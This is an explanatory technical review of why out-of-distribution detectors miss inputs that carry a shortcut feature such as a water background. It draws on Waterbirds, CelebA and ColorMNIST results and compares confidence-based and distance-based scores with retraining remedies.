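# Why out-of-distribution detectors miss inputs that carry a strong shortcut feature, and whether detecting distribution shift is enough

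## What a detector measures and what a shortcut is

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. A classifier trained to sort photographs of birds will give even a picture of a boat a bird label, because it can only output bird labels. An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and flags the input when the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Whoever runs the system can then discard the classifier's answer or ask a person to look. Inputs from the distribution that produced the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD).

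Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a simple detector and a standard way to evaluate detectors. They were concerned about silent failures, such as a diagnostic model that gives a confident wrong answer on a case it should refer to a doctor. Like theirs, most later detectors compute their scores from the classifier itself. Such a detector therefore depends on what the classifier learned, and it can miss an unfamiliar input that carries a shortcut the classifier relies on.

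### From photograph to probability

Much of the research on this problem uses Waterbirds, a set of images that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built to study backgrounds that mislead a classifier. They took birds from one collection of photographs and backgrounds from another, which let them control how often the two agree. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. As *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes the set, gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, every other species counts as a landbird, and 95% of each type appears on its usual background in training. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the training counts:

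| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

A neural network classifies such a photograph in stages. Most of its layers turn the pixels $x$ into a feature vector $z(x)$, a list of numbers that serves as the network's internal representation of the image. A final layer turns that vector into one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

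$$p_k(x)=\frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\sum_j \exp f_j(x)}$$

With a logit of 4 for waterbird and 1 for landbird, the network gives waterbird a probability of 95%. Logits of 1 and −2 give the same 95%, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. A detector that uses only these probabilities therefore can't distinguish the two cases, but one that uses the logits can.

In this field, "feature" can mean either a property of the image, such as the presence of water, or an entry in the network's internal vector. Below, "feature" alone means the property, and "feature vector" means the internal vector.

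### Shortcut and core feature

A core feature, such as a waterbird's bill, shape or plumage, makes the label true in every setting. A shortcut predicts the label in the training data without making it true, as a water background does for waterbirds. Papers also call shortcuts spurious, environmental or nuisance features, and core features invariant, stable or semantic features. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) measures the strength of the link between background and label with a number $r$, the share of waterbirds on water, which is set equal to the share of landbirds on land. At $r=0.5$ the background carries no information about the type of bird. In the original Waterbirds set, $r$ is about 0.95.

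*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from elsewhere. For example, a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others. Testing on scans from the same hospitals cannot expose this rule, because those scans contain the same tokens.

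In the Waterbirds dataset, a rule that used only the background would correctly classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on the set until it classified every training image correctly. On new images, it scored only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, but it averaged 97.3% across the same mix of birds and backgrounds as in training because the hard combinations are rare.

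Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define a shortcut more strictly. In training, it must carry information about the label that the core feature lacks, and in deployment it must carry none. Waterbirds fails the first condition. The bird's body already determines the label, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. The background therefore adds nothing for a network that has learned to recognise the bird. The looser definition suits the image studies better, but it leaves open why training would produce a network that uses the background at all.

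### Why training favours the shortcut

Networks learn shortcuts partly because of the loss that training reduces. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the training set. A network that gives each of two labels a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. On the counts above, a network that used only the background could at best give waterbird 85% over water and landbird 98% over land, for a loss of about 0.17. The background alone therefore provides most of the possible improvement, and it fails to match the bird in only 240 images. Geirhos and colleagues say that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

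This does not fully explain the preference, since the core feature alone could bring the loss to zero. Puli and colleagues studied the question in a linear classifier with 300 inputs. One input was a core feature that always matched the label, one was a shortcut that was ten times as large and matched the label in 90% of training examples, and the other 298 were random noise. Gradient training on such data tends towards the max-margin solution. An example's margin is the classifier's output, taken as positive when it points to the correct label, and the max-margin solution has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Where the shortcut matches the label, a weight of 0.1 on it adds as much margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature, because the shortcut is ten times as large. The classifier got the exceptions, where the shortcut did not match, right by fitting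 their noise. It reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on test data where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label in 90% of examples. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when exceptions are few and the shortcut and the number of inputs are both large enough.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. The core feature is the "exclusive or" of two inputs, so neither input alone helps predict the label. The shortcut is a single input. The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially fast from the start, while the core feature begins far behind. Once the shortcut classifies most examples by a wide margin, those examples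 contribute almost nothing to further updates, and the core feature's growth stalls.

Their proof covers cases where the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In their simulations with a large enough fixed share, the network learns the core feature later but keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. Waterbirds has a fixed share of 5%, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the network seems to learn the features in the same order. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst combination, close to what a rule based on backgrounds would achieve. Its score on the worst combination reached 60.0% only with full training.

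How much a network relies on a feature depends on more than the feature's simplicity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from its "availability", meaning how easily a network can extract it, and finds that networks can rely on a readily available feature more than its predictive value justifies.

Theorists still disagree about how general the preference is. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that training on the full dataset at each step favours shortcuts, whereas training on small batches favours core features. This may conflict less than it appears to with LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose method uses batches, since their proof needs very large batches, which give nearly the same updates as the full dataset. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective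 on Simplicity Bias*, predict that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as data accumulates, once the better fit justifies the added complexity. More data would help only if it contained exceptions to the shortcut, so a million more photographs of waterbirds, all on water, would not penalise reliance on the background.

### Kinds of shift

A detector's inputs can depart from the training data in more than one way. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the standard division. Semantic shift brings new classes: a boat has no correct label in a system that offers only "waterbird" and "landbird". Covariate shift changes the inputs and leaves the correct labels alone, as when the same birds appear in fog or in cartoons, or when half of the waterbirds suddenly stand on land. A detector of semantic shift should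 flag the boat. Whether any detector should flag the gull in fog depends on the purpose of the warning, since the classifier may still label the gull correctly. (Flagging wrong predictions, whatever caused them, is a separate task known as failure detection.)

Ming and colleagues further divide inputs from unknown classes into two kinds. A spurious OOD input, such as a boat on a lake, has a familiar shortcut but no core feature of a known class. A non-spurious OOD input, such as a cat indoors, has neither. Both are semantic shift, and a detector should flag both.

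### Three scores and their assumptions

Confidence-based detectors work from the network's output. The simplest uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP) from Hendrycks and Gimpel:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k p_k(x)$$

The detector treats a low score as a sign that the input is OOD, on the assumption that a network spreads its probability more evenly over the classes when an input is unfamiliar. Confidence on unfamiliar inputs only has to be lower than on ordinary ones, so it can still be high. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The detector still ranked noise as more suspicious than a real digit about 90% of the time, because confidence on real digits was usually even higher. The method is crude, but *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) called it a baseline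 that is "nontrivial to surpass", and Li and colleagues describe it as still highly competitive.

The energy score also belongs to this family, but it uses the logits before softmax discards their overall size. In its basic form it is

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=\log\sum_k \exp f_k(x)$$

This is the negative of the quantity called energy, so a high score again means "familiar". For logits of 4 and 1 the score is 4.05, and for logits of 1 and −2 it is 1.05, although MSP is 95% in both cases. The assumption is that training produces large logits for inputs like the training data, and that an unfamiliar input does not produce a large logit for any class.

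Feature-based detectors work from the feature vector and ask how far it lies from the vectors of the training images. The best-known uses the Mahalanobis distance, which Li and colleagues write as the score

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_c\,(z(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the training vectors spread in each direction. The formula gives the distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to that spread. A deviation of 3 units counts as 1 in a direction where the training data has a standard deviation of 3, and as 36 where the standard deviation is 0.5. Using this distance to detect OOD inputs assumes that the vectors of each class form a roughly Gaussian cluster and that unfamiliar inputs land outside all of the clusters. For the boat on the lake,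 the second assumption requires the feature vector to record something that separates boats from birds. A network trained only to separate two kinds of bird may not record it, because the training task may not have required it.

### Thresholds, FPR95 and AUROC

A score becomes a detector once someone chooses a threshold. Developers usually set it to accept 95% of ID inputs, which requires no OOD data. For example, a developer could sort 1,000 bird photographs held out from training by score and set the threshold so that the lowest 50 fall below it. Those 50 are false alarms, which the developer tolerates in order to detect OOD inputs.

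FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that this threshold accepts as ID, so lower is better. (The name stands for the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, where "positive" means accepted as ID.) A detector with an FPR95 of 74% accepts 74 of every 100 OOD images and flags 26. Its flags are less useful when OOD inputs are rare. If 1% of 10,000 incoming images are OOD, the detector flags 26 of the 100 OOD images and 495 of the 9,900 ID images, so about one flag in twenty is correct.

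AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more suspicious than a random ID input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose three bird photographs have MSP scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and two boat photographs have scores of 0.90 and 0.60. The boat has the lower score in five of the six pairs of a bird and a boat, so the AUROC is about 83%.

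AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Using the energy score on a version of Waterbirds with $r=0.7$, Ming and colleagues measured an AUROC of 81% and an FPR95 of 74% on scenes of water and land. An OOD image can score lower than most bird photographs and still pass, because the threshold is set low enough to accept 95% of them.

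## How a shortcut keeps a model confident on unfamiliar inputs

A Waterbirds classifier may treat the water in a photograph of a boat on a lake as evidence of a waterbird, even though the photograph contains no bird. Ming and colleagues were the first to measure how such shortcuts affect OOD detection. They trained classifiers on data in which they controlled how often a shortcut matched the label, then counted how many unfamiliar images a detector accepted as in-distribution. In their mathematical model, a shortcut alone can produce any level of confidence.

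### Three datasets with a controlled shortcut

Ming and colleagues treat an image $x$ as a combination of two sets of features:

$$x=\tau(z_{\text{inv}},z_e)$$

The core (invariant) features $z_{\text{inv}}$ depend on the label, the environmental features $z_e$ depend on the setting, and the function $\tau$ turns both into pixels. Spurious and non-spurious OOD inputs both lack the core features of every known class, but only the spurious ones have $z_e$ from a familiar setting. A known bird in a new setting is neither kind. Ming and colleagues treat this covariate shift as a test of how well a classifier generalises, and don't expect a detector to flag it.

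The Waterbirds training sets had $r$ at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The spurious OOD images were views of water and land from Places, a large collection of scene photographs. The experiment therefore mainly tests familiar backgrounds without a bird, and provides less evidence about new objects, such as a boat, in front of those backgrounds. The non-spurious images came from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and from two other scene collections, LSUN and iSUN.

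Ming and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to test gender rather than background as the shortcut. The classifier had to tell grey hair from other colours. Its training set contained 6,136 men and 1,262 women with grey hair, and 1,262 men and 6,136 women with other hair colours. A classifier that labelled all men as grey-haired and all women as not grey-haired would therefore have been correct for 82.9% of the images. The spurious OOD images showed bald men, who have the visual cues to gender but no hair colour.

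ColorMNIST consists of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and the classifier had to tell 0 from 1. Here $r$ is defined differently than for Waterbirds. It is the share of zeros on red and also the share on purple, and likewise the share of ones on green and the share on pink. At $r=0.25$, all four colours are equally common behind both digits, so colour carries no information. At $r=0.45$, 90% of zeros are on red or purple. The tested values of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 correspond to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on the Waterbirds scale. The spurious OOD images were other digits on the same four colours, and the non-spurious ones were textures and scenes.

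In each case they trained ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network, four times per setting and used the energy score to detect OOD images.

### Detection as the correlation grows

On Waterbirds, FPR95 for spurious OOD images rose from 59.89% at $r=0.5$ to 74.39% at $r=0.9$. At $r=0.7$, the detector accepted 74.22% of the spurious images and 37.35% of the non-spurious ones. The table below compares these results with those for ColorMNIST, with columns for the share of training images whose background matched the label. The numbers after ± are standard deviations over the four runs, and the non-spurious figures are averages over three image collections.

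| FPR95 (%) | 50% match | 70% match | 90% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, spurious | 59.9 ± 12.4 | 74.2 ± 13.1 | 74.4 ± 12.5 |
| Waterbirds, non-spurious | 19.2 | 37.4 | 51.3 |
| ColorMNIST, spurious | 5.4 ± 1.8 | 13.5 ± 1.9 | 30.5 ± 10.4 |
| ColorMNIST, non-spurious | 0.2 | 0.4 | 7.6 |

The 14.5-point rise on Waterbirds could be due to chance. The standard deviation is about 12 points over only four runs, so the rise is less than twice its standard error. Almost all of the rise occurs between $r=0.5$ and $r=0.7$. AUROC followed a similar pattern, falling from 88.5% to 81.0% and then to 79.8%.

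ColorMNIST provides much better evidence than CelebA that a stronger correlation harms detection. The first increase on ColorMNIST, from 5.4% to 13.5%, is about six times its standard error, and the second more than doubles the figure again. On CelebA, FPR95 for bald men was 70.18% at $r=0.7$ and 71.28% at $r\approx0.8$, a difference well within the variation between runs. Ming and colleagues did not try weaker correlations on CelebA because too few training images would have remained.

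CelebA does show a large gap between the two kinds of OOD input. At $r\approx0.8$, the detector accepted 71.28% of the bald men but only 17.35% of the iSUN scenes, 18.85% of the LSUN scenes and 5.63% of the house numbers. Ming and colleagues found such a gap on every dataset and with all five scores they compared.

The shortcut does not explain the whole gap, however. A photograph of a bald man resembles the training images in many ways besides gender, since it shows a face in a similar pose and was probably taken at a similar event, while a house number shares none of this. In the Waterbirds results at $r=0.5$, the background carries no information about the label, so a classifier gains nothing by using it, yet the detector still accepted 60% of the landscapes and only 19% of the non-spurious images. Most of the difficulty with landscapes therefore arises even without a correlation to exploit.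 On ColorMNIST, the acceptance rate started at only 5%, so the correlation accounts for most of the final 30%.

The non-spurious results are harder to explain. On Waterbirds, FPR95 for these images rose by 32 points as $r$ went from 0.5 to 0.9, more than twice the rise for spurious images, although they were not supposed to carry the shortcut. Ming and colleagues observe that LSUN and iSUN contain scenes, which resemble the training photographs more than house numbers do. But FPR95 for house numbers also rose, from 15.3% to 43.9%, though with a standard deviation of 24 points at $r = 0.9$. A classifier that relies on backgrounds may have learned to respond to colours and textures found in almost any picture, so it might treat a blue wall behind a house number as weak evidence of water. If so, images carry the shortcut to different degrees, and a strong shortcut can weaken detection even for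 images that don't obviously contain it.

A developer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect that one of the ColorMNIST classifiers was much less safe to use with a detector than another. The classifiers labelled between 99.97% and 99.99% of ID images correctly at every value of $r$, while the share of unknown digits that the detector accepted grew almost sixfold. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell from 96.9% at $r=0.5$ to 94.7% at $r=0.9$.

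### Whether the background decides the answer

These results show that detection gets worse as the correlation grows, but not why. If the background is responsible, the classifier should label an empty lake a waterbird and an empty field a landbird. Ming and colleagues found that the classifier labelled 93.9% of the OOD images with water as waterbirds and 80.7% of those with land as landbirds. They also found that 86.5% of the bald men were labelled as grey-haired.

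A classifier that ignored the background would be unlikely to sort landscapes this way, so the check is good evidence that the background determines the label when no bird is present. The CelebA figure is more ambiguous. Bald men and grey-haired people both tend to be older, so the classifier may have responded partly to signs of age. Ming and colleagues report only an average for each background, so it is also unclear whether the sorting on Waterbirds was equally strict at $r=0.5$.

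Even if a classifier sorts images strictly by the shortcut, that doesn't fully explain why a detector misses unfamiliar ones. The classifier can choose "waterbird" by only 51% to 49%, and a confidence-based detector would then flag the image. A full explanation also has to show that the shortcut affects the classifier's confidence.

### How a shortcut produces confidence

Ming and colleagues do this with a simplified problem. There are two classes, $y=1$ (say, waterbird) and $y=-1$ (landbird), and a share $\eta$ of the training images belongs to the class $y=1$. Within each class, both kinds of feature follow a Gaussian distribution:

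$$z_{\text{inv}}\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_{\text{inv}},\,v_{\text{inv}}I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\,v_eI)$$

The means of the two classes are negatives of each other, and $v_{\text{inv}}$ and $v_e$ are the variances. The classifier can combine the environmental features into a single shortcut value, $s=p^\top z_e$, where $p$ is a vector of length 1. A large positive $s$ means the background looks like water, and a large negative $s$ means it looks like land. In class $y$, $s$ has mean $ym$, where $m=p^\top\mu_e$, and variance $v_e$.

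Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a waterbird. The shortcut's contribution to the logarithm of the odds is the difference between two squared distances, one from $s$ to the landbird mean and one from $s$ to the waterbird mean, divided by twice the variance:

$$\frac{(s+m)^2-(s-m)^2}{2v_e}=\frac{2ms}{v_e}=2\beta s,\qquad \beta=\frac{m}{v_e}$$

The core features contribute a term of the same form, so that in total

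$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)}=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}+\frac{2\mu_{\text{inv}}^\top z_{\text{inv}}}{v_{\text{inv}}}+2\beta s$$

The formula adds up the evidence from the bird and from the background, and nothing in it requires that there be any evidence from the bird. For an unfamiliar object whose features lie at right angles to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$, the middle term is zero. If the two classes are equally common, the first term is zero as well, and the probability depends only on the background:

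$$P(y=1\mid x)=\sigma(2\beta s),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

This is the core of the theorem that Ming and colleagues prove. For any confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, there is an input with no core signal that receives exactly that confidence. With equal classes, its shortcut value is

$$s=\frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

A classifier that used only core features would give the same input a probability of 50%, and an MSP detector would flag it.

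The theorem establishes that such inputs exist, but not that they are common. An example helps show when they are. Let the shortcut have variance 1, so that $\beta$ equals the class mean $m$. Confidence of 99% requires $2\beta s=\log 99$, or about 4.60. Suppose also that the backgrounds of birdless water scenes vary in the same way as those of waterbird photographs.

| | $m=1$ | $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|
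| Training images that the shortcut alone would classify correctly | 84% | 98% |
| Shortcut value needed for 99% confidence | 2.30 | 1.15 |
| Birdless water scenes that reach this value | 10% | 80% |

With the weaker shortcut, only an unusually watery picture produces 99% confidence, because the required value of $s$ is 2.30, well above the average of 1. With the stronger shortcut, the required value is 1.15 and the average is 2, so even a picture with less water than usual can reach 99% confidence. The stronger shortcut raises confidence because each unit of $s$ counts for more and typical backgrounds have larger values of $s$.

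A detector compares these scenes with ordinary photographs, in which the bird adds evidence. Suppose the core features of such photographs also reduce to one number, with class mean 2 and variance 1. The MSP threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary photographs is then a confidence of about 94% when $m=1$ and 99.9% when $m=2$, because a stronger shortcut also makes the classifier more confident about real birds. Despite the higher threshold, the share of birdless water scenes that the detector accepts rises from 37% to 63%. The energy score would give the same result in this example if the two logits were equal and opposite, because it would then rank all images in the same order as MSP.

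The Gaussian model explains how a shortcut raises confidence, but not why confidence on unfamiliar images can be high without one. In the model, if the background carries no information, $\beta$ is zero, every birdless scene gets a probability of 50%, and the detector flags all of them. When the background carried no information in the experiments, the real detector still accepted 60% of the landscapes on Waterbirds and 5% of the unknown digits on ColorMNIST. The difference arises at least partly because the theorem assumes that an unfamiliar object contributes no evidence. Ming and colleagues remark that the result still holds if the object's features are random and independent of the label. That is doubtful for a trained classifier, because it applies fixed weights to whatever features it receives, and random features will rarely cancel out exactly. The prow of a boat, for example, might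 look slightly like a bird's bill.

### Why several environments may not help

Training data from several environments might expose the shortcut. The background that goes with waterbirds may differ between nature reserves, while the birds look the same. It seems that a classifier would then have to rely on the birds to be optimal at every reserve.

Ming and colleagues show that a classifier can rely on background features and still be optimal, given the features it uses, in every environment. Suppose waterbirds appear in front of open water at one reserve and in front of reeds at another. The combined amount of open water and reeds is then equally informative at both reserves, so the classifier can give it the same weight at each. In their model, such a combination always exists when there are at least as many background features as environments and the class means in the different environments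 are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). Real photographs have many background features, so the condition is easy to meet.

Such a classifier may even perform better than one that uses only core features. Drawing on earlier work about invariant learning, Ming and colleagues note that a predictor based purely on the environment has the lower error in every environment if the shortcut separates the classes more widely, relative to its spread, than the core features do. (A further condition applies if the classes are unequal in size.) Training that rewards low error would then favour the shortcut. This is consistent with their own tests, in which none of the training methods designed to find invariant classifiers clearly improved detection.

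### Later tests of the same effect

In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath (2023) repeated the experiments. They call spurious OOD inputs "shared-nuisance OOD". Using the energy score on Waterbirds at $r=0.7$, they measured an AUROC of 82.1%, close to the original study's 81.0%. They kept the training sets the same size at every strength of correlation, so the amount of data can't explain the trend.

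Detection with MSP and other output-based scores again got worse as the correlation grew. In some cases, AUROC was at or below chance.

Zhang and Ranganath suggest this happens because the classifier's output depends almost entirely on the shortcut. Images of a boat on water and a gull on water then produce nearly the same output, so any score computed from that output will also be similar. In the Gaussian model, $2\beta s$ has become so large that the evidence from the bird makes little difference. An unfamiliar background can still produce an unfamiliar output, so the detector may still work for non-spurious inputs. This explains the gap between spurious and non-spurious inputs better than it explains the sharp rise in accepted non-spurious images on Waterbirds.

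They also found that results on Waterbirds depend on the random seed used to generate the dataset, which affects how birds and backgrounds combine. Exact percentages from one version of the dataset may therefore not hold for another. For CelebA they used a different task, classifying hair as blond or not, but their results followed the same trends.

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 and adds a setting that combines several shortcuts, such as a background and an object that often appears beside the one to be classified. Its spurious OOD images again include scenes from Places and bald men, partly because few suitable datasets exist. Separate research groups have produced the direct evidence on strong shortcuts, but they used a small set of images in which the "unknown class" is often just the absence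 of a bird or of hair.

Whether the problem matters in practice depends on how often unfamiliar things appear in familiar settings, which Zhang and Ranganath argue is the normal case. A factory wants to find defective products on its own floor, under the same lights and in front of the same machines as the good ones. Similarly, a hospital would see an unfamiliar disease on a scan from its usual scanner, with whatever marks that scanner leaves. Benchmarks that pair bird photographs with house numbers are poor tests of such cases.

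### Confidence without a planted shortcut

Li and colleagues studied networks without a planted shortcut. They tested 14 models that classify photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection. The OOD images came from three sets: ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the 1,000 classes), iNaturalist (plants and animals), and Textures (close-ups of surfaces and patterns).

With MSP, the average FPR95 over all models and image sets was 66.5%. It was also above 60% for the energy score, the largest logit, and entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. A detector that scored images at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, so these scores carry some information. Larger models trained on more data did better but still missed many images. On ImageNet-OOD, FPR95 with MSP was 83.2% for ResNet-18 and 56.2% for the largest model, which had learned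 its features from 142 million images. With the largest logit, that model's FPR95 was 44.8%.

On some kinds of image, such as the "striped" category of Textures, all of the confidence-based scores performed about as well as chance, and the networks were as confident about stripes as about ordinary ImageNet photographs. A natural shortcut could be responsible, since ImageNet includes zebras and tigers and a network may treat stripes as strong evidence for one of them. Li and colleagues did not test which features the networks relied on, so this is a guess.

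In a smaller experiment, a simple network learned to tell cars from trucks and was then shown dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two. The pictures clearly showed dogs, so poor image quality or mistaken labels cannot explain the result.

A network can also be unsure about images from its training distribution. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from more than one class, such as a desk with both a keyboard and a mouse, so the network has good reason to be unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty was significantly higher on these photographs than on other ID images. A detector separating them from ImageNet-OOD had an AUROC of only about 60%. Setting a stricter threshold to catch confident OOD images would therefore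 wrongly flag many of these photographs.

In the same study, Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained on the MultiNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of ID examples. For OOD examples, they used sentence pairs from SNLI, which is based on image captions, and QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia articles. On SNLI, FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7%, no better than scoring at random. They write that FPR95 exceeds 92% on QNLI, but the values in their appendix range from 82.6% to 88.4%.

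The SNLI result is weaker evidence against detectors than the ImageNet results. SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so this is a covariate shift in which BART can still answer correctly, and may well do so. A confident answer to a caption is a problem only if it is wrong. In the ImageNet tests, an object outside the 1,000 classes cannot receive a correct label.

### Who showed what

Ming and colleagues directly tested whether detectors fail on inputs with a strong shortcut, and Zhang and Ranganath credit them with first noticing that familiar shortcuts make detection harder. Li and colleagues, who published four years after Ming and colleagues, sometimes get the credit for showing this failure, but they do not vary the strength of a shortcut in their main experiments or appendices, and they do not cite the earlier test.

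Li and colleagues argue more broadly that a classifier learns whatever features separate its own classes, and that an unfamiliar object may happen to have one of those features. In their example, a classifier of cats and dogs confidently labels an aeroplane because one of the aeroplane's features matches one that distinguishes the two animals. The argument applies whether that feature is a shortcut or a core feature.

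The two accounts therefore lead to different predictions about a classifier that has no shortcut to use. In the Gaussian model of Ming and colleagues, such a classifier would give the boat on the lake a probability of 50%, which would trigger a warning. If Li and colleagues are right, a classifier that recognised waterbirds purely by bill shape could still be confident about a boat whose prow had the right shape.

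## Four views of what has gone wrong

Researchers disagree about what to fix when a detector accepts a photograph of a boat on a lake as familiar. Some would replace the score, because the network may encode something unusual about the boat that its confidence doesn't reflect. Others would retrain the classifier so that its answer no longer depends on the water. Li and colleagues doubt that either fix can be reliable, since training a network to separate two kinds of bird doesn't require it to learn about boats. Still others would change the goal and flag wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs.

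### The score is at fault

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, consider medical images that contain an unfamiliar artefact, such as a ruler in a photograph of a mole. Confidence-based detectors rely on the ruler lowering the network's confidence. They argue that the ruler can instead raise confidence if it resembles a pattern that went with one diagnosis in the training data and so acts as a shortcut. They also cite a theoretical result that networks built from ReLU units, a standard component of image classifiers, give high confidence to images far from the training data.

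Both reasons can hold even if the ruler leaves a trace inside the network. The early layers respond to simple visual patterns, so the ruler may stand out there even if the last layer uses it as evidence for a diagnosis.

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which introduces a detector called SPROD, locates the loss of information in what a classifier estimates. A classifier estimates $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given the input. A distance-based detector approximates $p(x\mid y)$, which measures how typical the input is of a class. Bayes' rule connects them:

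$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x\mid k)\,p(k)}$$

The division leaves only a comparison between the known classes, so if an input is a million times less typical of both classes than an ordinary photograph, that factor cancels.

Suppose a feature vector has two entries, each with variance 1 within a class. Waterbirds centre on (2, 0), landbirds centre on (−2, 0), and the two are equally common. Photographs at (2, 0) and (2, 5) both have a 99.97% probability of showing a waterbird, because the 5 in the second entry adds 25 to the squared distance from each centre. A confidence threshold can't separate the two photographs, but a Mahalanobis detector would flag the second because it lies five standard deviations from the nearest centre.

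The argument holds only if the feature vector records what is unusual about the input, as the second entry does here, and a distance can detect this without examples of OOD inputs.

A shortcut makes confidence even less reliable for detection. If the classifier relies on the background, it can assign higher confidence to a boat on water than to a real waterbird on land, so any threshold strict enough to flag the boat would also flag the bird. Distance-based detection can fail too. Most waterbirds in the training set appear on water, so their average feature vector partly reflects the water, and a boat on water may lie close to it.

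SPROD therefore uses several averages per class. It matches each training image to the nearest class average and computes a separate average for the images matched to the wrong class, which are likely to be birds on unusual backgrounds. SPROD then reassigns every image to the nearest average within its class, recomputes the averages, and scores new inputs by their distance to the nearest one. The method requires no retraining or background labels.

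Anthony and Kamnitsas would still use the network's confidence. In their view, distance from the training data shows that an image is unusual but is a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is right. They propose first removing images whose features are far from the training data, then removing those on which the network is unsure. Doctors must review more images as a result.

### The classifier is at fault

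Zhang and Ranganath attribute the misses to a classifier whose output depends almost entirely on the background, $f(x)\approx g(z_e)$. If the unfamiliar images have the same mix of backgrounds as the familiar ones, this classifier's AUROC for telling them apart is close to 50%, whether the score is MSP, energy or entropy.

Zhang and Ranganath's remedy is to train a classifier that cannot succeed by using the shortcut alone. They consider all the distributions that differ only in how birds and backgrounds are paired. A classifier that used only backgrounds would fail on some, so one that does well on all of them must use the bird. They claim only that such a classifier is more likely to give a boat an unusual output. It might still respond to some part of the boat as it would to a bird.

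*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) provides the basis for this training. It estimates what the data would look like if label and shortcut were independent. One way to do so is to give each training example the weight

$$w=\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid z_e)}$$

With the Waterbirds counts given earlier, a waterbird gets a weight of 0.27 on water and 14.7 on land, while a landbird gets 5.2 on water and 0.78 on land. Waterbirds then make up 23% of the total weight on either background, so the background no longer helps predict the label. The 56 waterbirds on land count as much as 825 unweighted images, so the result depends heavily on a few photographs.

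Zhang and Ranganath separately explain why feature-based detectors fail. Feature vectors contain information about the background no matter how strongly it correlates with the label, and this makes a boat on water look more like a gull on water. They concede that a perfect estimate of the distribution of familiar feature vectors would still let a detector identify the boat as unfamiliar, provided the vectors contained what distinguishes it. Real estimates contain errors, which do more harm when only a few entries in the vector distinguish the boat and many describe the water.

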